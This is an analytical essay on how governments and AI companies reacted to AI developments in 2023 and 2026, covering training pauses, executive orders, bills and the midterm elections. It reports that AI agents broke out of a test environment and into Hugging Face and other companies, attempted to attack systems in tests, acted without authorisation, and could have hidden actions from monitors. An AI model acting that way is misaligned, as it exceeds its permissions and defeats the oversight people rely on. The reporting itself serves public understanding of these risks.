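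In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, though it later moved back toward pausing. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change is understandable, since a company that pauses while its rivals continue may only fall behind, but it made Anthropic's decision to pause depend on its competitors as well as on its own models.

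Nine months later Anthropic paused anyway. On 30 November Amodei announced that it had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches human intentions and values). In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reposted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he called this a substantial delay in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

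Amodei denied that an incident had prompted the delay. He did not cite a threshold either, but said Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. Outside pressure may have contributed. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes a protest by more than 100 people outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and a statement from a coalition of critics that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) links the growing pressure on the industry to AI models that appeared to evade human instructions.

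Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened, despite the delay, whereas Google's parent company lost 9 per cent in a day in 2023 over a faulty chatbot. The rise is weak evidence that investors now reward caution, because rumours that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption could also have affected the price.

The companies have not stopped competing. Amodei still considers a full halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable, but he wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build its successor. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. It also plans to publish a framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes (2026), *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*). At a staff meeting in September, Altman raised the idea of a pause coordinated with rivals. On the day of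 Amodei's announcement, he called for limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, but insisted that companies must keep building smarter systems (Landymore (2026), *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

### Attention, competition, capability or incidents?

The table gives the best-supported cause of each reaction and the strongest alternative or additional cause.

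| Reaction | Date | Best-supported cause | Other possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's code red and Bard | December 2022 – March 2023 | Competition, set off by public attention | Pressure from Microsoft before ChatGPT |
| ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Capability that Anthropic could not rule out | General concern about AI |
| High biology rating for ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | Capability that OpenAI could not rule out | General concern about AI |
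| OpenAI's code red | December 2025 | Competition, set off by a rival's model | – |
| High cyber rating for GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | Measured and expected capability | – |
| Anthropic drops its pause pledge | February 2026 | Competition | – |
| Restricted release of Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Capability | Limited computing power |
| OpenAI's first training pause | July – August 2026 | Incident | Evidence that Astra might be Critical |
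| Critical cyber rating for GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Measured capability | Extra care after the Hugging Face attack |
| OpenAI's second training pause | September 2026 | Incident | Public and staff pressure |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | September 2026 | Internal tests of behaviour | Public and staff pressure |
| Anthropic delays its next model | November 2026 | Unclear | Critics, industry incidents, rising capability |

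Public attention is the best-supported trigger for only one of these reactions, which was Google moving faster. Capability led to both caution and speed, since a dangerous ability in a company's own model led to safeguards, while a rival's strong model led OpenAI to hurry. The incidents consistently led to caution, but only two cases are clear. Both were at OpenAI when its models were also becoming much more capable, so the same break-in by a weaker agent might not have stopped training for two weeks.

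Attention is also harder to detect than the other causes. A company can publish a test score or the date of a break-in, but it is unlikely to admit that it delayed a model because of protesters or worried employees.

### Companies mark their own work

Most of the evidence about these decisions comes from the companies. OpenAI defined the Critical level, ran or arranged the tests and decided that Astra had reached it. It also reported that Astra never tried to attack the surrounding systems in a simulated hacking test, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56 per cent of runs. Four weeks later it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over unauthorised behaviour, so one version's perfect test result did not guarantee that the next version would behave as well.

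Anthropic also grades itself. In February 2026 it set a goal of using its own methods to find ways past its safeguards on chemical and biological weapons as effectively as outside participants in its reward programme could. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company ran the comparison and declared the goal complete in October, nearly three months early. Mowshowitz sees a further problem with self-reporting. He says Anthropic prepared one safety document to satisfy California's SB 53 and kept another as its real policy, and he doubts that lawmakers could specify a risk report that a determined company could not game.

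The ratings could be biased in either direction. A low rating lets a company sell a model sooner and with fewer restrictions, but a high one may help advertise how powerful the model is. The date of a rating shows when a company acknowledged a capability, which may be later than when the model acquired it.

Outside checks have begun, with mixed results. METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this by late October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In November OpenAI began a pilot with assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which it describes in *Our first phase of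 embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz welcomes such arrangements but argues that the companies promised evaluators employee-like access and are giving them less, partly to protect intellectual property.

Some incidents also became public only because someone outside the company asked about them. In September 2026, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a security test in May.

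## Was the reaction to AI agents in 2026 larger?

American politicians probably paid more attention to AI in 2026 than in 2023, and they usually acted sooner. But by early December 2026 the federal government had adopted no lasting, binding rule on how companies test and release AI models. The yearly counts needed to compare 2026 with 2023 are not out yet, so we can't yet say that the 2023 surge was the biggest AI has produced.

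Much of the reaction in 2026 was not to AI agents either. Four events triggered it, and only the attack on Hugging Face was clearly about agents doing something their developer had not allowed.

| Trigger | Date | First reaction | Main result by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | Meeting with bank chiefs, apparently the same day | Executive order on voluntary testing, 2 June |
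| Attack on Hugging Face | July | Statement in the House within days | Letters to OpenAI and several bills, none of them law |
| Warnings from Anthropic staff and Dario Amodei | September | Calls for new rules the same week | Voluntary White House accord, 29 September |
| Midterm elections | 3 November | Votes on 41 local measures | About 40 local decisions against data centres, and a new majority in Congress |

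### Officials acted on a model few people could use

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that would have left AI companies largely free of new rules. Eighteen days later Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to an urgent meeting about the risk that such models would help hackers.

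GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* (2026) puts that meeting three days after the announcement, but it probably took place the same day. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026), published on Friday 10 April, dates it to that Tuesday, 7 April. A memo from the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), gives the same date. The first press reports came two or three days after the meeting, which may explain GZERO's later date.

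If the meeting was on 7 April, Bessent and Powell must have known about the model before the public did. The speed of the meeting is a little less impressive because the bankers were already in Washington that day for other meetings. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said so when he confirmed the meeting in an interview quoted in Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

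The executive order took eight weeks, and the plan weakened along the way. In May Hassett said on television that the White House was studying a process in which companies would release risky models only after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug". The draft that followed had a voluntary 90-day review period. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the White House invited company heads to a signing on 21 May and cancelled it about three hours beforehand. David Sacks, who had by then left his post as Trump's AI adviser, had telephoned the president that morning. Trump told reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

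Trump signed the order on 2 June. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) calls the May draft nearly identical, but the signed order cut the review period from 90 days to 30. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) treats the shorter period as the most important change, and as a compromise between officials worried about national security and those opposed to regulation.

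Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the National Security Agency is to decide, with the help of classified tests, which models have advanced enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The Treasury is to lead a clearinghouse that coordinates finding and fixing software flaws. Nothing in the section on models may be read as authorising compulsory licensing or approval.

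### Did officials link the order to Mythos?

At least one senior official did so on the record. Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* (2026) reports that in the May interview, Hassett spoke of an "all-of-government effort" to test Mythos before its wider release. He said the order would set out a process for future AI systems that "also potentially create vulnerabilities", and by saying "also" he treated Mythos as the model for the rule. MeriTalk adds that he expected the White House to apply the order, or whatever other tool it chose, to Mythos first.

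The order never names Mythos, but its threshold depends on hacking ability, which is what had alarmed people about that model. Frazier and Rozenshtein also suggest that the Treasury may have got the clearinghouse, an unusual job for a finance ministry, because Bessent played a large role in AI policy after Mythos.

The administration was also under other pressure to change direction. OpenAI had unveiled its own model capable of hacking, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Days before the cancelled signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures from Trump's political movement had asked the president for compulsory testing. Voters were also turning against AI and data centres. But none of this explains a meeting on 7 April, and the administration's change of direction came soon after the announcement.

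Mythos is therefore a serious problem for the idea that policy follows mass use. Only about 50 organisations had access to it at first, while ChatGPT had a million users in five days. The administration had recently labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over military use of its models. Yet administration officials met Amodei on 17 April, and afterwards the White House spoke much more warmly about the company.

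Officials may not have seen the capability for themselves. GZERO Media reported about two weeks after the announcement that CISA, the government's main civilian cybersecurity agency, still had no access to the model. Many officials were relying on Anthropic's account of what Mythos could do, and perhaps on its partners' accounts. The same test results might have had less effect if they had come from a company that officials trusted less. The White House may also have wanted to use Mythos itself, which GZERO Media offers as a reason for the warmer tone. The case shows that policy can change without mass use, but the announcement made news around the world, so publicity may still have been necessary.

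The government could also use an institution it had created after ChatGPT. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which began as Biden's AI Safety Institute, evaluates AI models, a job nobody in the US government had in 2023. It signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in the week of Hassett's interview. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and had carried out 40 evaluations with a staff of about 30.

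### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The government took its strictest step ten days after the voluntary order, under a different law. By June Anthropic had released a newer model, Mythos 5, along with Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) describes as its publicly accessible version. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Mayer Brown calls this use of export controls unprecedented.

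Anthropic responded by switching off both models for every customer. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, the company said the government believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The Wall Street Journal traced the letter to concerns that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised with the White House. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and the risk was no greater than with models already on the market.

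The Commerce Department ended the controls on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, 2026). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had worked with Anthropic in the meantime to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

Capability alone does not explain this episode. Fable 5 was presumably about as capable on 30 June as on 12 June, and the same administration was loosening controls on advanced chip sales to China. Dean Ball, who had advised the administration on AI, called the ban "baffling". The head of a very large company complained directly to the White House, and that complaint may have mattered as much as any test.

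The closest counterpart from 2023 is Italy's order against ChatGPT, which made the chatbot unavailable there for four weeks. In both cases an authority used existing powers to act on a specific complaint about a widely used product, so a count of new AI laws would include neither. Two weeks before the ban, Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that without a settled process the government would improvise under pressure and overreach.

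### The attack on Hugging Face

On 23 July three Republicans and three Democrats in the House introduced the FRONTIER Act. One of them, the Republican Erin Houchin, argued for it by citing the break-in at Hugging Face, which had become public only days before. She said in the sponsors' press release that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment "just this week". On the same day Ted Lieu, who in 2023 had introduced a resolution written by ChatGPT, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act with the Republican Nathaniel Moran. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, it would require developers of advanced AI to keep a working way to shut down their systems. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown.

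The attack cannot have produced the FRONTIER Act, because work on the bill had started much earlier. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) noted that a bipartisan discussion draft was released in the first week of June. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes the July bill as the legislative text for one part of an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act. The Kill Switch Act may have a similar history, since members rarely write a bill and find a partner in the other party within a few days. A bill's date alone is weak evidence that it was a reaction, as with the EU's Council text of December 2022.

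Jay Obernolte, the lead sponsor, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, as shown in LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and his office's release, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The earlier draft probably also explains why Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) gives the date as June.

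The FRONTIER Act would be much stricter than the June order. Large developers would have to publish how they manage risk, report serious incidents and submit to independent audits. A new under secretary of commerce would license the auditors. If a company's work presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", the commerce secretary could restrict or suspend that work, and the company could face civil or criminal penalties for disobeying. In return, the bill would give developers one national standard and override state laws on AI development for three years.

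The House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan listed no further action by early September. It had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Lori Trahan, the leading Democratic sponsor, was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also require companies to disclose when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends in January.

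The Stop Rogue AI Act is a clearer reaction to the attack. Two House members, one from each party, announced it on 9 September and cited Hugging Face as their reason. The bill would require federal standards writers to develop ways for organisations to find, identify and control the AI agents running on their systems. On the same day, the Republican senator Josh Hawley asked OpenAI for details of the break-in. Richard Blumenthal, his partner in earlier AI hearings, wrote separately about reports that OpenAI's agents had used public websites to coordinate. Several other legislators had sent similar requests in the weeks before. The top Democrats on the relevant House committees later asked five AI companies to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review.

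An incident gives legislators specific questions to ask. A senator can demand to know when OpenAI discovered the break-in and whom it told, but would have trouble finding similar questions to ask about o3's benchmark scores. Agent security may also be easy to legislate on. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) calls it perhaps the most manageable AI issue for a divided Congress, because the Stop Rogue AI Act relies on familiar cybersecurity measures such as inventories, access controls and logs. Members can support these measures without agreeing on whether AI might escape human control.

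### Warnings from inside the companies

The widest reaction in Congress came in the second week of September, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. His colleague Evan Hubinger publicly agreed and wrote that "AI could kill all humans". The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* describes the response as broader than after earlier warnings from staff at the two companies, because it drew in legislators who rarely spoke forcefully on AI.

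They included Patty Murray, the top Democrat on the Senate committee that funds federal agencies, and Mark Kelly, a possible presidential candidate. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked the Speaker of the House for a special session on AI. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate's commerce committee, talked about "catastrophic risks" on a daytime television show. Then on 12 September Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him.

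William Saunders's warning to senators about o1 in 2024 had led to little, so a trusted insider's warning is not always enough to move Congress. By the time Coxon spoke, however, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, the heads of the leading laboratories were about to agree with much of what Coxon said, and an election was eight weeks away. Coxon's post also spread across a social network within hours, while Saunders had spoken at a hearing that few people watched. The July attack probably made Coxon easier to believe, and Coxon's warning probably gave legislators a reason to return to the attack.

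Many of the proposals that benefited were older than the warnings. The independent senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced on 3 September that they would seek a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, had said in July that he had been working on an AI bill "for quite a while". His bill revives one that he and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced in November 2023, so part of the 2026 legislation originated in the previous surge. The politics changed suddenly and people with finished proposals brought them forward, which is close to what Kingdon's theory would predict.

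President Trump called the talk of AI destroying the world a "hoax", and Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that companies "can self-police". Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found in mid-September that no AI safety bill had enough support to reach the floor. Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in any depth at their weekly policy lunch, even while it dominated the news. Republican Senator John Kennedy tried to pass a bill for a kill switch that companies, not the government, would control. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms.

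That week, on 9 September, California Governor Newsom signed the first state law on how independent auditors may evaluate AI products. The legislature had already passed it, so Coxon is unlikely to have influenced it.

### What the White House accord requires

The accord of 29 September is not legally binding. Trump signed it with Altman, Amodei, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord's measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, are largely voluntary, but that it leaves room for regulation later. A company that ignored it would break a public promise and do some damage to its reputation.

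Biden's White House had obtained very similar promises from seven companies in July 2023, almost eight months after ChatGPT's release. The 2026 accord came faster, about ten weeks after news of the Hugging Face attack and 17 days after Amodei's essay, but the kind of result was much the same. Trump had dismissed the danger as a hoax two weeks before signing. He may have come to value a public gesture, or preferred companies' promises to the laws that members of Congress were demanding.

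### Data centres at the ballot box

On 3 November voters gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of Congress. The main evidence that AI contributed to the result is an NBC exit poll, in which 23 per cent of voters called AI "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called it a "major" factor. The widely quoted 56 per cent is the sum of these two figures.

Crowell & Moring and The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* describe the issue as AI and data centres, while Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, mention only data centres. Even with the broader wording, a voter angry about electricity bills and a voter afraid of human extinction would give the same answer, so we cannot tell from the 56 per cent how many people voted with AI risk in mind.

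Voters also ranked the issue below others. Nazzaro and Frazin report that the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy topped voters' concerns. In a Wisconsin poll before the election, voters put data centres below the cost of living and immigration. One investment analyst told Reuters that the result looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump, a much stronger claim than this evidence supports.

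The local ballots are easier to interpret because they were directly about data centres. Ballotpedia and CNBC counted 41 measures to restrict data centres in ten states, 21 of them in Ohio. Voters sided against the industry on all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota. That total of 40 is slightly below the "over 40" that Crowell & Moring report, but trackers disagree and some results were still provisional. The measures ranged from outright bans to non-binding advisory votes, so the 40 results don't amount to 40 new laws.

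Opposition to data centres and distrust of AI tend to go together. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters expect AI to do more harm than good, and that these voters oppose a data centre in their community. People who think AI will help society are more open to one. Fear of AI may make people object to data centres, or a fight over a local data centre may make people think worse of AI. Earlier CBS polling found that people were worried about the environment and the use of resources, which suggests a simpler motive for much of the opposition.

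Other polls measure concern about AI itself a little better. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast", and in an October survey, 66 per cent of registered voters wanted more regulation of it. Neither result shows what people feared. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may be worried about jobs, for example.

Politicians have treated data centres and AI safety differently. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a federal permitting bill that would also protect households from the power costs of data centres. No AI safety bill had come close to that margin. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican who had once wanted his state to be the centre of AI development, said before the election that the state would stop issuing permits for new data centres. He lost to a Democrat who called the halt a pretence and promised a moratorium.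 Abbott changed position because of the costs voters saw around them, and a new model's abilities had very little to do with it.

Of the four triggers, the midterms are the strongest evidence that public attention leads to policy. But that attention was mainly on land, water and electricity. Rules that address those complaints would not require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities, though they could slow AI development by making it harder to build computing capacity, or could just move the construction to another state.

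A Democratic Congress will probably hold more hearings and demand more documents. Passing laws will be harder, because Democrats won 56 Senate seats, most bills need 60 votes, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Jones Walker expects the new majority to rely on investigations and its control of agencies' budgets. Several incoming members have detailed plans for AI, including Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53. In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI safety caucus to help Congress respond quickly when an AI system causes an incident.

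### Governments outside the United States

The 2023 reaction was much more international than the 2026 one, with major decisions in Rome, Brussels and Beijing and at the Bletchley summit. Of the four triggers of the 2026 reaction, the midterms were purely American, and the best documented responses to the other three came from Washington.

Mythos is a partial exception. The European Commission confirmed on 1 June that it had agreed with Anthropic on access to the model (PPC Land, 2026). Allied governments had also begun using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems. Eleven days after the Commission's announcement, the Commerce Department's letter cut them off from the newer models. The political response in Europe was largely about dependence on the United States. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country relying on others for its technology could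 be "unplugged overnight". Europeans who shared his concern about American power over AI might want more AI development at home rather than stricter rules.

Europe also had less need for new legislation because the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025. Officials worried about Mythos could use that law. A comparison based on newly adopted rules would include the Act's adoption but not its later use.

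### Setting 2026 beside 2023

| Measure | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Witnesses at AI hearings in Congress | 131 | Not yet in the AI Index |
| AI bills proposed in Congress | 171 or 181 | Not yet in the AI Index |
| State AI laws | 49 in the full year | 109 by 1 July |
| Presidential order on AI models | Compulsory reports on the largest training runs | Voluntary testing for up to 30 days |
| Companies' promises to the White House | Seven companies, July | Six companies, September |
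| Model taken offline after a government order | ChatGPT, in Italy, four weeks | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide, 18 days |

State laws offer the only numerical comparison here. States passed 109 AI laws in the first half of 2026, more than twice as many as in all of 2023. The comparison is imperfect because Stanford HAI counted the 2023 laws and Brennen counted the 2026 laws, but their totals for 2025 were close, so a difference in method is unlikely to explain so large an increase. The agents did not cause the increase, however. State output had been high since 2024, states had passed more laws by the same date in 2025, and all 109 laws came before the attack on Hugging Face.

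The argument that AI drew more political attention in Washington in 2026 than in 2023 rests on the wider range of politicians and proposals involved. In 2023 the best-known proposals came from a few members of Congress with a long-standing interest in AI, such as Blumenthal, Hawley and Lieu. By the autumn of 2026 the leaders of both parties in the Senate and House were answering questions about AI legislation, and legislators had proposed kill switches, audits, incident reports, liability for developers and an outright ban on superintelligence. The exit polls and ballot measures can't be compared with 2023, which had no national election. The AI Index has not yet published its count of witnesses for 2026, and the total may include hearings on Nvidia and its chip sales to China, which have little to do with how AI agents behave.

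The American response was stricter in one way in 2023 and in another in 2026. Biden's 2023 order created a standing legal duty for developers, which Trump's 2026 order avoided. But in 2026 an American official took a model away from its users, which none had done in 2023.

The US government moved faster in 2026. Trump signed his order eight weeks after Mythos, while Biden signed his eleven months after ChatGPT. But speed is a poor measure of how concerned officials were, because a voluntary order is quicker to prepare than one that assigns work to many agencies. Officials in 2026 also already had a testing centre, agreements with companies and three years of draft bills.

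A fair comparison of adopted rules has to cover the same length of time after each event. In mid-April 2023, four and a half months after ChatGPT's launch, the United States had no new federal rules on AI models, and the executive order was more than six months away. Early December 2026 is also about four and a half months after the attack on Hugging Face. If rules again follow hearings by about a year, most of the rules prompted by the events of 2026 will be adopted in 2027.

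## What should a model of the policy response take as its input?

The best input depends on which response the forecaster wants to predict. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, AI systems became much more capable, fewer witnesses testified on AI in Congress, and the states passed three times as many AI laws. A model with capability as its only input would get the direction of change right for state laws but wrong for congressional testimony. Public concern fits the state laws better than capability does, but a forecaster would have to predict that concern first.

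### Five candidate inputs

Let R be the response in a given year, such as the number of new laws. In each formula below, the constant a is the response when the input is zero, and the weight b is how much the response grows with each extra unit of input.

- **Capability level:** R = a + bC, where C is the best score any AI system has reached, for example on the ECI.
- **Capability gain:** R = a + b(C − C₀), where C₀ is the best score a year earlier.
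- **Salience:** R = a + bA, where A is the attention AI gets from the public, the press or officials.
- **Novelty:** R = a + b(O − E), where O is the performance people observe and E is the performance they expected.
- **Harm and everyday use:** R = a + bH + cU, where H is the visible harm AI has done, U is the share of people who use it, and c is a second weight.

The constant matters because the ECI has no natural zero. The best score rose from 125.8 at the end of 2023 to 154.7 at the end of 2025, an increase of 23 per cent. If Epoch had placed its two reference models 100 points lower, the same improvement would have been from 25.8 to 54.7, more than doubling the score. Calling a policy response "proportional to capability" is therefore meaningless on this index, though a response can still rise by a certain number of laws per point.

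The same belief can also be stated in terms of either capability level or capability gain. Laws usually stay in force, so the strictness of regulation builds up over time. Someone who thinks total strictness follows the level of capability should therefore expect each year's new rules to follow that year's gain.

Novelty needs a further rule for how expectations change. A simple one is

new E = E + k(O − E)

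where k, between 0 and 1, is the speed at which people learn. If k is 1, they expect the next system to match the last. People may also learn the trend itself. The best ECI score rose about 17 points in 2024 and 12 in 2025, so someone who expected 14 points a year would have been slightly impressed the first time and slightly disappointed the second. Novelty can be negative even when the technology improves, as with GPT-5.

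A model that predicts hearings from salience risks circular reasoning if it measures salience by officials' attention, because hearings are part of that attention. Public or press attention is a safer input for predicting hearings.

### Barnett's forecast and his critics

Barnett makes the policy response depend on use as well as capability. He expects governments to adopt broad rules as companies deploy increasingly powerful systems widely. In a reply to a critic, he wrote that policies would get much stricter "as AI becomes a larger part of our life". One could write this as R = a + bCU, where R is the policy response, C is capability, U is use, and a and b are constants. Under this model, a very capable system that nobody uses adds nothing to the response.

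He gives three reasons to expect a sensible response. The first is that people think ahead and often take expert advice. The second is that AI will improve continuously and noticeably over years, which leaves time to study its failures. The third is that people naturally care about not being killed by it. The reasoning models o1 and o3 fit the second reason poorly, because they improved in ways that most people did not notice.

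Barnett also made a checkable forecast, giving a 60 to 90 per cent chance that before 2035 the United States will adopt AI safety rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. Such rules might require developers to test a model in a simulated world or use a second model as a lie detector. By early December 2026 the country had no lasting federal rule on how companies test models, but Barnett's deadline was eight years away.

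Several people who replied to Barnett's essay credited the policies of 2023 to organised effort by people worried about AI, which would be another input to the model. Barnett answered that there is little value in predicting what would happen without these people, since they will almost certainly intervene. That is reasonable for someone who only wants to know what regulation will look like in 2035, but it doesn't help a donor decide whether to pay for advocacy. It also leaves out lobbying by the other side. Companies and other groups employed far more AI lobbyists in 2025 than in 2022.

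Other critics warned that the trend could reverse. One gave a 40 per cent chance that by late 2025 respected people in AI safety would consider Biden's executive order largely unhelpful or disappointing. Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. The revocation does not settle that prediction, which was about the order's merits, but it does show the weakness of a model in which the policy response rises with AI capability alone. To produce a repeal while capability keeps rising, the model needs another input that can outweigh capability. Another critic pointed out that the tobacco and asbestos industries held off serious regulation for decades, although their harms were much easier to understand than those of AI.

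Barnett's clearest disagreement with the salience view is over whether strict regulation requires public concern. He wrote that even if fewer than one in ten Americans named AI as the most important issue in 2028, he would not conclude that regulation would be weak, because experts and officials could still write strict rules. The reporting duty in Biden's order partly supports him, since few voters had an opinion on computing thresholds. But the White House wrote that order in a year when AI was constantly in the news.

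### Does use matter more than capability?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor emphasize use even more. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes "a long causal chain" between improvements in AI and effects on society, and argues that risks arise when people deploy a system, not when a company develops it. Their argument is mainly about impact, but if they are right, a government that reacts to impact would react to deployment.

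The reasoning models fit this view fairly well. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that hardly anyone was using "thinking" models nearly a year after the first ones came out, so a formula based on U would correctly predict little response to o1. But it would be badly wrong about Claude Mythos Preview, predicting little response because few people could use it.

The choice between capability and use as the input matters less if powerful systems spread quickly. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's normal-technology view, disputes the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. If the reply is right, capability and use will rise almost together. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, capability could run years ahead of use, and a forecast based on capability would predict strict rules much too early.

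### Pressure that builds up

In all five formulas, the response rises steadily with the input and arrives in the same year. *A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) instead presents a friction model that produces the long pauses and sudden jumps of punctuated equilibrium.

They start with an imaginary institution that acts on information at no cost:

R = bS

Here S is the signal, the information about a problem that reaches the institution, and b is the weight the institution gives it. Real institutions have to bargain, overcome vetoes and notice the problem in the first place. If these costs are a fixed amount F, the formula becomes

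R = bS − F

with no response until bS exceeds F. Weak signals then produce nothing, and every stronger signal gets a response reduced by the same amount.

Jones and Baumgartner think it is unrealistic to treat friction as fixed. Opponents can use the system to block a change, but they may start supporting it once it has momentum, so the system can dampen its response to a weak signal and amplify its response to a strong one. In some simulations they make the response proportional to the cube of the signal, R = bS³. If b is 1, signals of 1, 2 and 3 produce responses of 1, 8 and 27.

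Their dynamic version also has a memory, which makes it more useful for AI. A simplified form is:

pressure Q = unanswered pressure from earlier + new signal S

if Q is above F, then R = bQ and the stored pressure returns to zero

if Q is at or below F, then R = λbQ and the unanswered part carries over

The efficiency λ runs from 0 to 1. At 0, nothing happens below the threshold.

Suppose that F is 10, b is 1 and λ is 0, and that four events produce signals of 4, 5, 3 and 6. Pressure rises to 4, then 9, then 12, which exceeds F and triggers a policy response of 12. The fourth event is the largest, but pressure has been reset to zero, so it reaches only 6 and there is no response. Anyone who compared each event with the reaction that followed would conclude that the third was extraordinary and that politicians had ignored the fourth.

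ChatGPT could be the third event and o3 the fourth. The Council of the EU had been working on general-purpose AI for a year before ChatGPT, so some pressure had built up in Brussels. There is much less sign of it in Washington. But nobody can observe F in advance, and a forecaster who chooses the threshold afterwards can explain almost any sequence of events. The stored pressure can also disappear without a response, since Jones and Baumgartner allow for problems that go away on their own.

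The main evidence is the yearly percentage changes in categories of the US federal budget from 1947 to 2003. There were more tiny changes and more huge ones than in a normal, bell-shaped curve. The changes would have followed a normal curve if governments had weighed many signals together and responded in proportion. Kurtosis measures this shape, and a normal curve has a kurtosis of 3. When Jones and Baumgartner simulated decisions based on five equally weighted indicators, the kurtosis was 2.94, and it rose to 5.65 when one indicator had 80 per cent of the weight.

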